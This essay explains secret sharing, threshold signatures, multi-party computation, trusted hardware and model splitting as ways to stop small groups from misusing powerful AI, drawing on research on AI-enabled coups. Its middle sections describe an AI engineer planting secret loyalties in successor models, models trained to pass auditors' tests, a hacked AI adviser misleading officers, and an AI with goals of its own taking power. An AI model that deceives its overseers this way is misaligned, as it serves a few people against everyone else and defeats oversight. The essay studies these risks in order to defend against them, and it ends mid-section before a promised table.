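# Distributed and cryptographic mechanisms for preventing misuse of powerful AI systems by small groups

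## What are these mechanisms, and what does the cryptography behind them do?

Distributed and cryptographic mechanisms for preventing AI misuse are technical arrangements that let a powerful AI system work only with the consent, or at least the knowledge, of several independent parties. They are meant to prevent one person or a few people from using such a system against the interests of everyone else, to gain power or cause large-scale harm.

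Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Usually one company has both, so a handful of people inside it can decide what the model does, and outsiders find out only if someone tells them. The proposals all replace trust in a single controller with a rule that several independent parties have to satisfy.

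Such a rule can apply to the weights, the chips, the decision procedure or the record of use. Several holders can each keep a piece of the model's weights, or of the key that decrypts them, so that nobody has a working copy alone. The chips can require signed permission from several bodies before they run. For decisions, the members of a group can vote, and a program that none of them controls can count the votes and apply the result. Every use of the model can also leave an entry in a record that outsiders can check. The record doesn't stop misuse by itself, but it makes misuse hard to hide, which helps only if exposure has consequences.

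Little of this exists for AI yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which a model can be trained or run only if all parties agree, and lists it as an unsolved problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found no real adoption of decentralised governance in mainstream AI. The underlying cryptography is much older, and people have used much of it for decades to protect money and documents.

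### Fingerprints and signatures

A hash function turns any data, from a sentence to a terabyte of model weights, into a short code of fixed length called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A company could therefore publish the hash of its model's weights without revealing them, and an inspector given access to the file a year later could check that it had not changed. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021) gives the example of WikiLeaks, which posted hashes of documents before releasing them. At least once, the released documents did not match the hash, so readers knew that someone had altered them after the hash was posted.

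Hashes also protect whole collections of records. To build a Merkle tree, the record keeper hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. That last hash is a fingerprint of the whole collection. To prove that one record belongs to a collection of a million, the keeper needs to show only that record and about twenty hashes, and can keep the other records private. If each new batch of records also contains the hash of the batch before it, the batches form a log that nobody can edit unnoticed, because changing an old entry breaks every link after it. The log cannot show uses of the model that the operator never entered.

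A digital signature links a message to a person or organization. The signer has two mathematically related numbers: a private key, kept secret, and a public key that anyone may know. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for the message. Anyone can verify it with the public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed. If a thief signs with a copied key, or an official signs under threat, the signature is indistinguishable from one the owner made willingly.

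### Splitting a secret

Suppose a laboratory encrypts its model and wants the key to be usable only by several people together. Cutting the key into five strips would work poorly, because each strip reveals a fifth of the key and losing one makes the rest unusable. Physical locks would also be impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. Every possible group of five needs a lock that they cannot open but any of the other six can. The cabinet would therefore need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

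Shamir's own solution, secret sharing, needs one number per person. It works because two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *t* points determine a polynomial of degree *t* − 1. In a *t*-of-*n* threshold scheme, any *t* of the *n* key holders can act together, but fewer cannot. To set one up, a dealer picks a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, then gives each holder the polynomial's value at a different point.

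Here is a 2-of-3 case small enough to do by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again. The secret is 7. The dealer draws a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x and three shares:

- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 12.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 17, which is 0 modulo 17.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

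Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret by combining their shares. From x = 1 to x = 3, the value goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. Dividing 10 by the two steps gives a slope of 5. Going back one step from holder 1's share, to x = 0, gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

Without another share, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 12 modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12; if it were 13, the slope would be 16, because 13 + 16 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 are as likely as they were before holder 1 received the share. More computing power would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret. This secrecy depends on the modular arithmetic, since with ordinary positive whole numbers a share of 12 would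 show that the secret was below 12. A real system uses an enormous prime in place of 17, so that guessing the secret is also practically impossible.

The dealer can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. A thief who steals one share before the replacement and another after it cannot combine them. Some holders can be given more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company where three shares are needed to sign a cheque, each executive has one share, each vice-president two, and the president three, so the president can sign alone. To judge whether a threshold prevents misuse by a small group, one therefore needs to know how many shares each person holds.

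A more serious limit is that plain secret sharing controls only the first use of the key. The cheque-signing device in the same example collects three shares, rebuilds the company's key, signs, and then destroys the key, and everyone has to trust it to do that last step. The problem is worse for model weights. Once enough holders have combined their shares to decrypt a model, whoever runs the machine it sits on can copy it, and the threshold no longer restricts what that person does.

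A threshold signature avoids this weakness when the secret being protected is a signing key. Each holder uses their share to compute part of the signature, the parts combine into one ordinary signature, and the full private key never exists in any one place. Allen and colleagues describe this as the most widely deployed use of joint computation in blockchain, where it protects customers' funds at commercial custodians. A simpler alternative is to require several separate signatures and check each one. A chip that runs only with permission from several bodies could use either method.

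### Ledgers, and how many liars they tolerate

Votes and records of use need to be stored where no single party controls them. A distributed ledger is an append-only record kept in identical copies by many computers that agree on each new entry. The best-known kind is a blockchain, which Garfinkel defines as a combination of the hash-linked log described above and a group of computers that stay synchronized with one another.

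Agreement is the hard part, because some computers may send conflicting messages to the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many such computers a group can tolerate. One example has a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. A loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander, so lieutenant 1 has to attack either way. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who did hear "retreat" has to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, and agreement fails.

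The same limit applies to larger groups, because one can divide them into three blocs and repeat the argument. In general, *n* participants can reach agreement despite *f* liars only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Ten participants can therefore guarantee agreement with up to three liars, but not with four.

This bound applies to unsigned messages. Lamport and colleagues also showed that unforgeable signatures remove it, because lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander. But their proof assumes that every message arrives and that the absence of a message can be detected. On the internet, participants can't tell a silent computer from a slow one, so they must be able to proceed after hearing from only *n* − *f* participants. The others may be honest but slow, in which case up to *f* of the replies received may be false. For honest replies to outnumber false ones, *n* − 2*f*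 must exceed *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1 even with signatures.

The mechanisms above count participants, so they require someone to know who the participants are. Where anyone can join, one actor can pose as thousands, which is called a Sybil attack. Open blockchains such as Bitcoin counter this by giving participants influence in proportion to a scarce resource, either computing power or a deposit of the blockchain's own currency, so creating extra identities doesn't give an attacker extra influence. However, richer participants get more influence, which is a drawback in a mechanism meant to prevent the concentration of power.

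A smart contract is a program on a distributed ledger that runs automatically when its conditions are met. For example, it might approve a request to train a new model once five of nine named bodies have signed it and a week has passed. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that uses smart contracts to carry out its rules and votes, typically with votes in proportion to the tokens each member owns. Every computer in the network repeats every step, so a contract can do only light computation and could not run a large model. A contract can also act only on the ledger. Outside information has to reach it through a relay service, called an oracle, and an entry refusing permission shuts down a data centre only if a machine or a person there is bound to obey it. Entries are public by default, which suits vote counts better than descriptions of what a model was asked to do.

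### Computing on data that nobody sees whole

Secret sharing can do more than store keys, because the holders can also calculate with their shares. For example, the secret 7 from before has shares 12, 0 and 5, and a second secret, 4, on the line 4 + 2x, has shares 6, 8 and 10. Each holder privately adds their two shares, which gives 1, 8 and 15 modulo 17. Holders 1 and 3 can then recover the sum of the secrets from 1 and 15. The slope is 14 / 2 = 7, and subtracting it from holder 1's total gives −6, which is 11 modulo 17. This equals 7 + 4, and the holders computed it without reconstructing either secret.

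Multi-party computation extends this trick to any calculation, letting several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. Addition takes almost no extra work, as above, but multiplication requires the holders to exchange messages. In 2008 more than a thousand bidders in a Danish sugar beet auction used the technique to settle prices without disclosing their bids, which according to Garfinkel was its first economically significant application. Several organisations could use it to run an AI model jointly without any of them having the weights. This would be a much stronger safeguard than sharing a decryption key, because their consent would be needed for every use.

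Computing this way is slow. According to figures that Allen and colleagues collected, the leading system of this type for language models takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours, and the models that people worry about are far larger. The protection also depends on the parties not secretly pooling their shares. Some protocols keep the data private as long as one party is honest, while others need more honest parties.

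Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar with one computer. It lets someone without the key calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result, which only the key can decrypt. A data centre could in principle run a model that it cannot read, while several outside bodies hold shares of the key and decide together which results to decrypt. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) describes this arrangement but rules it out for training large neural networks, along with multi-party computation, because of the overhead. Garfinkel estimated the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption at very roughly a factor of a billion, using measurements that are now old. Reuel and colleagues report a hundredfold slowdown for the best encrypted deep learning. These estimates cover different tasks and differ widely, but even at the lower one, work that now takes one data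 centre would need a hundred to finish in the same time.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel illustrates this with balls and cups. Alice wants to show Bob that two cups contain equally many balls without revealing how many. She puts a secret number of balls into a bucket and announces what the total will be after she pours in either cup. Bob picks the cup, she pours, and he counts. If the cups were unequal, her announcement could be right for only one of them, so she would fail half the time. With a new secret number each round, her chance of bluffing through twenty rounds is less than one in a million, and Bob still does not know how many balls a cup holds.

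A company could use the same principle to prove to an auditor which model produced an output. It publishes the hash of an approved model's weights and supplies a proof with each output that it came from those weights. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. The computation required is again an obstacle. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of around a minute for simple networks of about 18 million parameters, and consider frontier language models several orders of magnitude out of reach. The proofs also cover only the outputs for which the company chose to produce them, so they cannot rule out that a second, unapproved copy was running elsewhere.

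### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run only approved code and to keep data secret even from its owner. It isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It also issues attestations, signed statements about which code or model the chip is running. Several parties could agree on a program, such as one that runs a model only on requests with three valid signatures, and check the attestation before any of them hands over their part of the key. Reuel and colleagues describe much the same use, which they call hypothetical.

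Allen and colleagues report that the protected mode on Nvidia's current AI chips slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and larger models hardly at all. Among the tools that hide a model or verify its use while it runs, this is the only one that could plausibly be applied to a frontier system today.

The security of a zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and that of multi-party computation depends on the parties not colluding. With trusted hardware, users have to trust the manufacturer. A manufacturer working with an intelligence agency could issue valid attestations for a chip that leaks everything, and nothing in the design would expose it. Manufacturers can also make mistakes. An accidental flaw in Intel's chips, known as ÆPIC Leak, let ordinary software extract secrets from protected programs and forge attestations.

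Chip designers built today's server versions to withstand hostile software, and gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Researchers have since extracted secrets by placing a device on the connection between processor and memory. A cloud customer worried about hackers may accept that risk because the cloud company guards the building. But in cases of small-group misuse, the suspected abuser may be the cloud company itself, and the design was not meant to stop an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

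### The price of a veto

A *t*-of-*n* rule can fail in two ways, whichever tool enforces it. If *t* holders collude, they can do whatever the rule was meant to prevent. If *n* − *t* + 1 holders refuse, die or lose their keys, too few remain to act. Shamir noted in 1979 that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyse it, and that the threshold sets how large a majority is needed to act and how large a minority can block.

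Lowering one of the two risks raises the other, as a numerical example shows. Suppose each holder is corrupt with probability 0.1 and, separately, unavailable with probability 0.1, in both cases independently of the other holders.

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to abuse it | Chance that enough are unavailable to block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
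| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |

Requiring everyone's consent makes abuse very unlikely but failure common. With 3-of-3, losing one key makes the secret permanently unrecoverable. A majority threshold reduces the risk of both abuse and failure compared with a single holder, and adding holders reduces both further, which is why schemes like 3-of-5 are popular. The relative importance of the two risks depends on what the rule guards. Blocking a request to start a dangerous training run may delay it by a few weeks, while blocking an emergency shutdown could be a disaster, so it makes sense to let a few holders stop a system but require many to start it.

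The gain also depends on most holders being honest. If each holder has a 30% chance of being corrupt, a 3-of-5 scheme fails 16% of the time. At 50%, the scheme is no safer than relying on one holder chosen at random.

Above all, this calculation assumes that the key holders are independent, but real ones often share an employer, a software supplier or a government. If a single event, such as a court order or a flaw in shared software, has a 1% chance of compromising all five holders at once, the risk of abuse under 3-of-5 rises from 0.86% to about 1.8%. Adding more holders who are exposed to the same event cannot bring the risk below 1%.

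## Which small groups are the proposals meant to stop, and why might ordinary safeguards fail?

How independent the key holders need to be depends on whom they have to stop. A thief, an employee and a chief executive start with very different powers, and the chief executive may control the safeguards that keep out the thief. The hardest case is when the people who run an AI company or a government use its best systems for their own ends. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this case at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies strategy for advanced AI.

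### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. An executive coup is carried out by a sitting head of state, who strips power from the courts, legislators and officials who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by force or threat of force between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies.

Both kinds depend on soldiers to follow the plotters' orders, civil servants to carry out their policies, and everyone else to keep working. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a few plotters can get this cooperation. Soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the new government. They might seize a radio station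 and announce victory, or call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and count on nobody objecting. Even a tenth of an army can win this way if the soldiers in the other nine tenths don't know that they all oppose the coup.

AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove a plotter's need for human helpers. Not all of these systems would have to be loyal to the plotter. Davidson thinks 10% would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

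This argument concerns systems that outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought said in April 2025 that these capabilities were far beyond existing AI, but that many researchers and company leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. The capabilities may also arrive at different times. Davidson told Filan that AI was already surprisingly good at persuasion, citing from memory an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written comments ranked near the top for changing people's minds. He expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a proof automatically but has to wait years to see how a political plan turns out.

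### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

The report's first concern is an AI workforce that openly obeys an institution's leader. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have, and that drones have never had to check whether their orders were legal. Davidson believes that a robot army loyal only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text, which doesn't mention robot armies, forbids one.

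Training the robots to follow the law would help, but somebody would still have to decide what they do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. Inside a company, an AI system working as an engineer and trained to carry out any legal instruction might agree to give the next model a hidden loyalty to the chief executive, because there may be no law against it. And in a war or an emergency, leaders could rush systems into service before anyone had resolved these questions.

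The second risk is hidden loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would then build their successors, passing on the loyalty, until a later generation was used in military equipment. By the time the army tested the equipment, the models that helped design it might already be loyal to the executive. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims, but Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover. In 2025, colleagues would also probably have noticed the extensive technical work needed to hide a loyalty in a prominent model. The danger therefore depends on AI taking over most AI research, and on outside auditors having weaker tools than the company they audit.

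The remaining risk is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The report gives three reasons why the number of leading developers could shrink further: training costs are rising, the first company to automate its research might pull away from the others, and a government might merge the leading projects into one. Access could also narrow within a company. Employees commonly use versions of a model with few safety restrictions. As models become more dangerous, the company might take those versions away from most staff while the chief executive demands an exemption, perhaps citing productivity. Once AI does the research, few other people would need access.

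The people left with access could break into military systems, get political advice their opponents couldn't match, or design weapons without workers who might report them. They could also use the AI to bring about the other two risks, for example by asking it how to persuade an army to adopt loyal robots or how to hide a loyalty from auditors.

### Objections

Filan asked Davidson why everyone else wouldn't use AI to stop the plotters. Davidson replied that the plotters would have an advantage their opponents could not easily copy. They would have better AI if their access were exclusive, and if they relied on loyal military robots, the government would own the machines and nobody else could install different software on them. An opposition party's AI could give excellent advice, but it would have no legal authority to act. This reply is more convincing for armies than for ordinary politics,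 where good advice matters a lot. Forethought agrees that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had the same capabilities.

Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. The nearest precedent he offered was a US fruit company that arranged one in a much poorer country. He pointed out that an arms manufacturer doesn't employ the soldiers, and that several manufacturers would have to cooperate. A single company supplying the AI for all military systems would face neither obstacle, which is a reason for armies to buy from several suppliers.

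Filan also suggested that plotters might be afraid of their own AI. An executive who has built a model that can hide its loyalties has reason to think it might also hide goals of its own, and even a 5% chance of that should worry someone with a comfortable life. Davidson answered that the company could keep some tests secret from the model, and that it would already have accepted a similar risk by releasing the model. Filan replied that a plotter would have to spread the model further and faster than the company had planned, which would add to the risk. Davidson agreed and found some hope in this. But the fear would deter only executives who take the danger seriously, and Davidson expects many companies to deploy their systems widely regardless.

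Davidson himself raised two further difficulties. Someone might keep a copy of the model and find its hidden loyalty five years later with a new test, so the plotters would have to destroy copies and training records without attracting attention. A real army would also have hundreds of different systems, built by contractors who already look for foreign sabotage, and even a very capable model might not get a hidden loyalty into all of them.

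These problems mainly affect companies. A president can publicly demand obedience and claim the demand is legitimate, but usually has to take control of the AI first, whereas a company's leaders already control it. Davidson did not settle whether presidents or company leaders were the more likely culprits.

### The mitigations, and who could remove them

The report recommends rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of power and information. It says AI should obey the law and refuse to help anyone build a hidden loyalty into a model. Companies should log how employees use powerful models, let outsiders audit the models, and tell several branches of government what the models can do. Armies should buy AI from independent developers, and autonomous weapons should have an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

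Some recommendations are simple forms of distributed control. Large groups of autonomous weapons could require approval from several officials, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective, and a court might also have a veto. A company could require several people's permission before anyone uses a model without safety restrictions. It could also hash the weights as soon as training ends and store the hash in several places.

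Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but they give several reasons to adopt them anyway. For example, a government cannot rewrite a contract without the supplier's agreement, and officials who would lose influence have a reason to resist. Many leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so the protections would stop them even if a determined effort could have succeeded. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to a determined leader. Stopping one requires a mechanism that keeps working after the leader has ordered everyone on site to turn it off.

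### What each adversary already has

The table below distinguishes five types of people a mechanism might have to stop, and adds the AI system itself as a possible sixth adversary. They might all want the same model, but each lacks something different.

| Adversary | What it already holds | What a distributed mechanism would have to take from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside thief | Hacking skill and money, sometimes a state's resources, but no permission to enter | Any single place where a complete set of weights, or the key to them, can be stolen |
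| Junior insider | A login, knowledge of the systems and permission to use some models | The ability to copy or run an unrestricted model alone |
| Company leadership | The weights, the chips, the staff and the power to write the access rules | The power to change the rules or run the model without outside consent |
| Government that commandeers the system | Police, courts, and physical control of buildings and people on its territory | The ability to collect enough shares within its own borders |
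| Coalition of key holders | Enough valid shares to satisfy the rule | The ability to assemble such a coalition easily or secretly |
| AI system | Access to the computers it runs on, and possibly a role in writing their software | Control over the software that checks for permission |

A mechanism can stop thieves and junior insiders while the company keeps full control, so neither threat is a strong reason to involve outsiders. To stop company leaders, a mechanism has to take away control that they already have and use every day. Either they must agree to give it up, or someone must be able to force them.

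A government can use its police to pressure all five key holders if they live in its country. Holders in other countries are harder to reach, but their own governments might then be able to block the system. Whether a government could lawfully order a developer to hand over its model is a separate question.

Cryptography offers no further defence against the key holders themselves, because the rule treats any coalition with enough shares as legitimate. Forethought notes a similar danger in training AI to defer to a committee on what the law means: the committee could stage a coup. People in human institutions can refuse to go along with a power grab, a safeguard that machines may lack. If a supreme court suddenly claimed the powers of parliament and president, the army would probably ignore it, but a chip designed to obey any three valid signatures out of five would still obey them. Choosing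 holders with opposing interests makes collusion harder, and a public record makes it harder to hide, but neither rules it out.

The AI itself is on the list because it might pursue aims that none of its users gave it. A coup leader might succeed with the help of such a system and then lose power to it. An AI could also weaken a signing threshold without breaking any cryptography, if the key holders rely on its advice. Five key holders who all ask the same AI whether to sign provide protection closer to that of one key holder than of five. In a similar scenario from Forethought, most officers in an army consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all at once that the coup already has broad support.

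### Ordinary safeguards and the people who administer them

Companies can already do a good deal to protect a model without giving outsiders a veto. Under least-privilege access, each employee's account can do only what the job requires, so someone who tests a model through a chat window cannot download its weights. Two-person approval requires a second employee to confirm a sensitive action, such as copying the weights to another machine. Companies can also separate duties, so the team that trains a model does not control its tests.

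Security levels set how strong all these defences need to be. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a scale that runs up to defences against the best-resourced states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe three of the attackers such scales consider: persistent groups without state backing, leading institutions with strong hacking skills, and highly resourced nation-states. Commercial testers can generally imitate the first and some of the second, but none can fully imitate the third, and companies often limit what testers may attack. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security assessments and would profit from more testing. Defences that can resist a foreign intelligence agency may not stop a chief executive, who does not need to break in.

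The other safeguards have the same problem. People have to decide what each job requires, appoint the second approver and investigate unusual activity. If those people report to the chief executive, the chief executive can change a job description, replace an approver or close an investigation. A second signature adds little protection if one executive chooses both approvers and dismisses anyone who refuses.

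Forethought therefore says that security measures must hold against the most senior insiders, whom it regards as the most significant threat. This is more a prediction about AI companies than a finding, because it rests mainly on the authority executives have and the access they might demand. But there is a precedent from government. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe Thinthread, a surveillance system that William Binney started as a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals and decrypted it only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. This safeguard could limit an analyst, but it could not stop the agency from abandoning Thinthread, which ended shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and was eventually replaced by a similar system without those protections.

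Internal safeguards can still hinder leaders by forcing them to involve more people, any of whom might refuse or talk. In an example Davidson gave Filan, the staff who shape a model's final behaviour are well placed to insert a hidden loyalty, and if they can see the test team's code, they can also train the model to pass the tests. Otherwise, they need an accomplice on the test team. This protection would shrink as AI systems replaced both teams, because systems that obey the same executive would not refuse.

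Hardware custody of the weights is the most promising exception, because it could limit administrators as well as ordinary staff. A company encrypts the model and lets it run only inside trusted hardware. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it for their cloud services, as are Amazon and Anthropic. However, a data centre's owner may still be able to attack today's chips physically.

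A proposed device, the secure weight module, would go further by sealing the weights and all the computation inside tamper-resistant hardware with no operating system. The surrounding computers could send it only a few kinds of request. Gekker and colleagues believe the device is several years from production. Firms they cite expect that it would take between 18 months and four years just to develop resistance to physical attack by states.

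Even a perfect module would leave the leadership with considerable power. They couldn't copy the weights out of the device, but they could still use the model through its normal interface, including for things outsiders would have vetoed. Someone who collected enough of the model's answers might also be able to train an imitation of it. Most work on confidential computing covers models in use, so a company would still have unsealed weights during training, which leaves many intermediate copies. A module added after training protects against leaders only if someone can confirm that no other copy survived.

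Whether the hardware limits the company's own leaders depends mainly on who holds the keys and approves software updates. Gekker and colleagues say that the chip vendor manages the keys by default in today's trusted hardware, but that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement. They leave open who should be in charge. If the developer holds all the keys, the module can protect the weights well from others, but it doesn't limit the company's leaders. Giving some of the keys to outside bodies would make the module a distributed mechanism, which would raise the same questions about collusion and vetoes as other distributed mechanisms.

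### What the restricted releases of 2026 show

Some of the concentration that Forethought predicted is now visible. In 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human guidance, too dangerous for public release. It gave access to its own staff, a few outside customers and, later, the partners in Project Glasswing, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The partners include Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

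OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with some features restricted. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to expand access and loosen those restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

In both cases, a private company considered its capability too dangerous for the public and decided who else could use it. A hospital or government outside the chosen group had to defend itself without the best tool. At least in hacking, the releases support Forethought's claim that companies won't share their most powerful capabilities widely.

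The releases are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Giving access to Anthropic's staff and a group of large companies is very different from giving it to one executive, and restricting a model does not show that anyone misused it. The releases also do not show how long a developer can keep such a lead. In the coup by hacking that the report describes, the attacker also needs an army that already relies on autonomous weapons, which no hacking tool can supply by itself.

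The restrictions are close to what Davidson and his co-authors recommended. They wanted strong cyber capabilities to go first to people who secure critical systems, and they wanted several parties to monitor that work, because finding a weakness to fix it looks much like finding one to attack. Neither release gave outsiders a binding say over who was on the list, so the company that had built the model still made the final choice.

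### One strong centre or many

A wider list is also dangerous because each extra person with a working copy of a dangerous model could use it, sell it or fail to protect it. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 1% with one holder, almost 10% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. This is a strong argument for having very few holders of something like a weapon that one person could use to kill millions. Forethought also acknowledges that merging the leading AI projects could reduce the pressure to race, leave more money for safety, and make the weights harder to steal.

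That calculation applies to copies of a model, but not to shared control of one. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three of the five key holders must agree before anyone can use the model. If each of the five has the same independent 1% chance of wanting to cause a disaster, the chance that at least three do is about one in 100,000. People call both arrangements "decentralisation", but arguments against handing out copies often don't apply to requiring several signatures.

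The first argument against a single centre of control is that the centre itself may be the danger. Peterson and colleagues, writing in the late 2010s, called a single AI in control of the world a "Benevolent Dictator" at best. They say political thinkers spent centuries asking who should rule, and made progress once they asked whether there had to be a single ruler. The designers of the US Constitution tried above all to avoid tyranny, even though checks and balances made government slower. For the same reason, Peterson and colleagues prefer many AI systems working for different people, with none able to dominate. They argue that anyone able to make one supreme AI behave well should also be able to prevent it from becoming supreme.

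Their last argument depends on the balance between attack and defence. Many AI systems can keep one another in check if no single one can do irreparable damage before the others respond. If one could release a deadly virus, a hundred well-behaved systems could not undo the harm. Peterson and colleagues recognise that their approach depends on good defences, and they regard secure computers as a precondition. They are pessimistic about meeting it because they think even a security measure that reduces performance by 3% is unlikely to spread widely.

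The right degree of centralisation therefore depends partly on which disaster seems more likely. Davidson told Filan that he considers AI-enabled coups more important than AI-assisted bioterrorism, although he had not compared the two in depth. He reasoned that many people want power and some of them will control advanced AI by default, while few people want to kill everyone and almost everybody powerful wants to stop them. But coups and pandemics call for different restrictions, and a society doesn't have to choose one level of access for everything. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools to defenders first, and keep weapons development in few hands, under the oversight of several branches of government. This is more sensible than a general rule for or against centralisation, though developers would have to separate abilities that often come together in one model.

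Peterson and colleagues would like all sides to deploy a shared defence system at the same moment, since that would require the least trust in any one institution. But whichever side is ready first has a reason to strike before the others catch up, if only because it fears they would do the same. They write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge." Sharing control of an AI model poses a similar problem. Until the keys or pieces are distributed, one developer has the whole model, and it has to give up sole control without knowing whether its rivals will do the same.

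## Can a model be split so that no group can copy it or run it alone?

If a developer agrees to give up sole control of its model, protecting the stored file is the easy part. File formats such as *CryptoTensors* (2025) already encrypt language models for distribution, and several holders can each hold a share of the key. But this protects the model only until the holders combine their shares to run it.

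### Split custody between countries

A proposal for governments in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has this problem. It is a work-in-progress note on how a group of countries could jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project would encrypt the model's weights, give each founding member a part, and allow decryption only if two thirds of the members agreed. The note suggests nine founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany), so any six could unlock the model and any four could block it.

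The United States would have 52% of the votes in the project and could decide most matters alone, but for decryption it would count as one country among nine. Forethought wants this rule because half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, whose government might seize them once AGI existed.

The rule would work well against a government that seized the data centres before anyone had decrypted the model. It would do little afterwards, because the project has to decrypt the model to use it, and a working copy would probably be in one of the American data centres. Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. These could stop the model from running in a seized data centre, but they could not stop a copy that someone had already moved elsewhere. The note proposes splitting the weights only "if technically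 feasible".

Control stays divided during use only if no machine ever holds all the weights in readable form. One way to do this is to give each party a different part of the network.

### Giving each party some of the layers

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, which Miljan Martic, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018, describes how two parties could train and run a network together. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice passes an example through her layer and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob. Bob finishes the calculation, measures the error, and works out how to adjust his weights. He also sends back the information Alice needs to adjust hers. After training, they run the model in the same way, but without adjusting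 the weights.

Both parties do ordinary arithmetic, so this takes little more computation than normal training. It also divides control from the start, whereas a key-sharing scheme begins with a finished model that somebody already has.

But Bob's layers, unlike a share in Shamir's scheme, tell him a lot about what is missing. He could put random numbers in place of Alice's layer and train the network until it worked again. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They assume an attacker who has all the training data, or a simulator of the environment, and every weight except the missing ones. They then measure security as a ratio:

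hardness = (training steps needed to complete the model) / (training steps needed originally to reach the same performance)

The ratio uses the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 1 means the attacker might as well start from scratch, and a hardness near 0 means the missing part offers almost no protection. One can also compute the ratio for partial recovery. At the 80% level, for example, the attacker stops after regaining 80% of the improvement that the original training achieved.

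The researchers trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three game-playing agents. They erased one layer or block at a time and retrained the network, repeating each experiment three to ten times. Retraining all the weights together usually worked better than freezing the known ones. The table gives median results for the better of the two methods.

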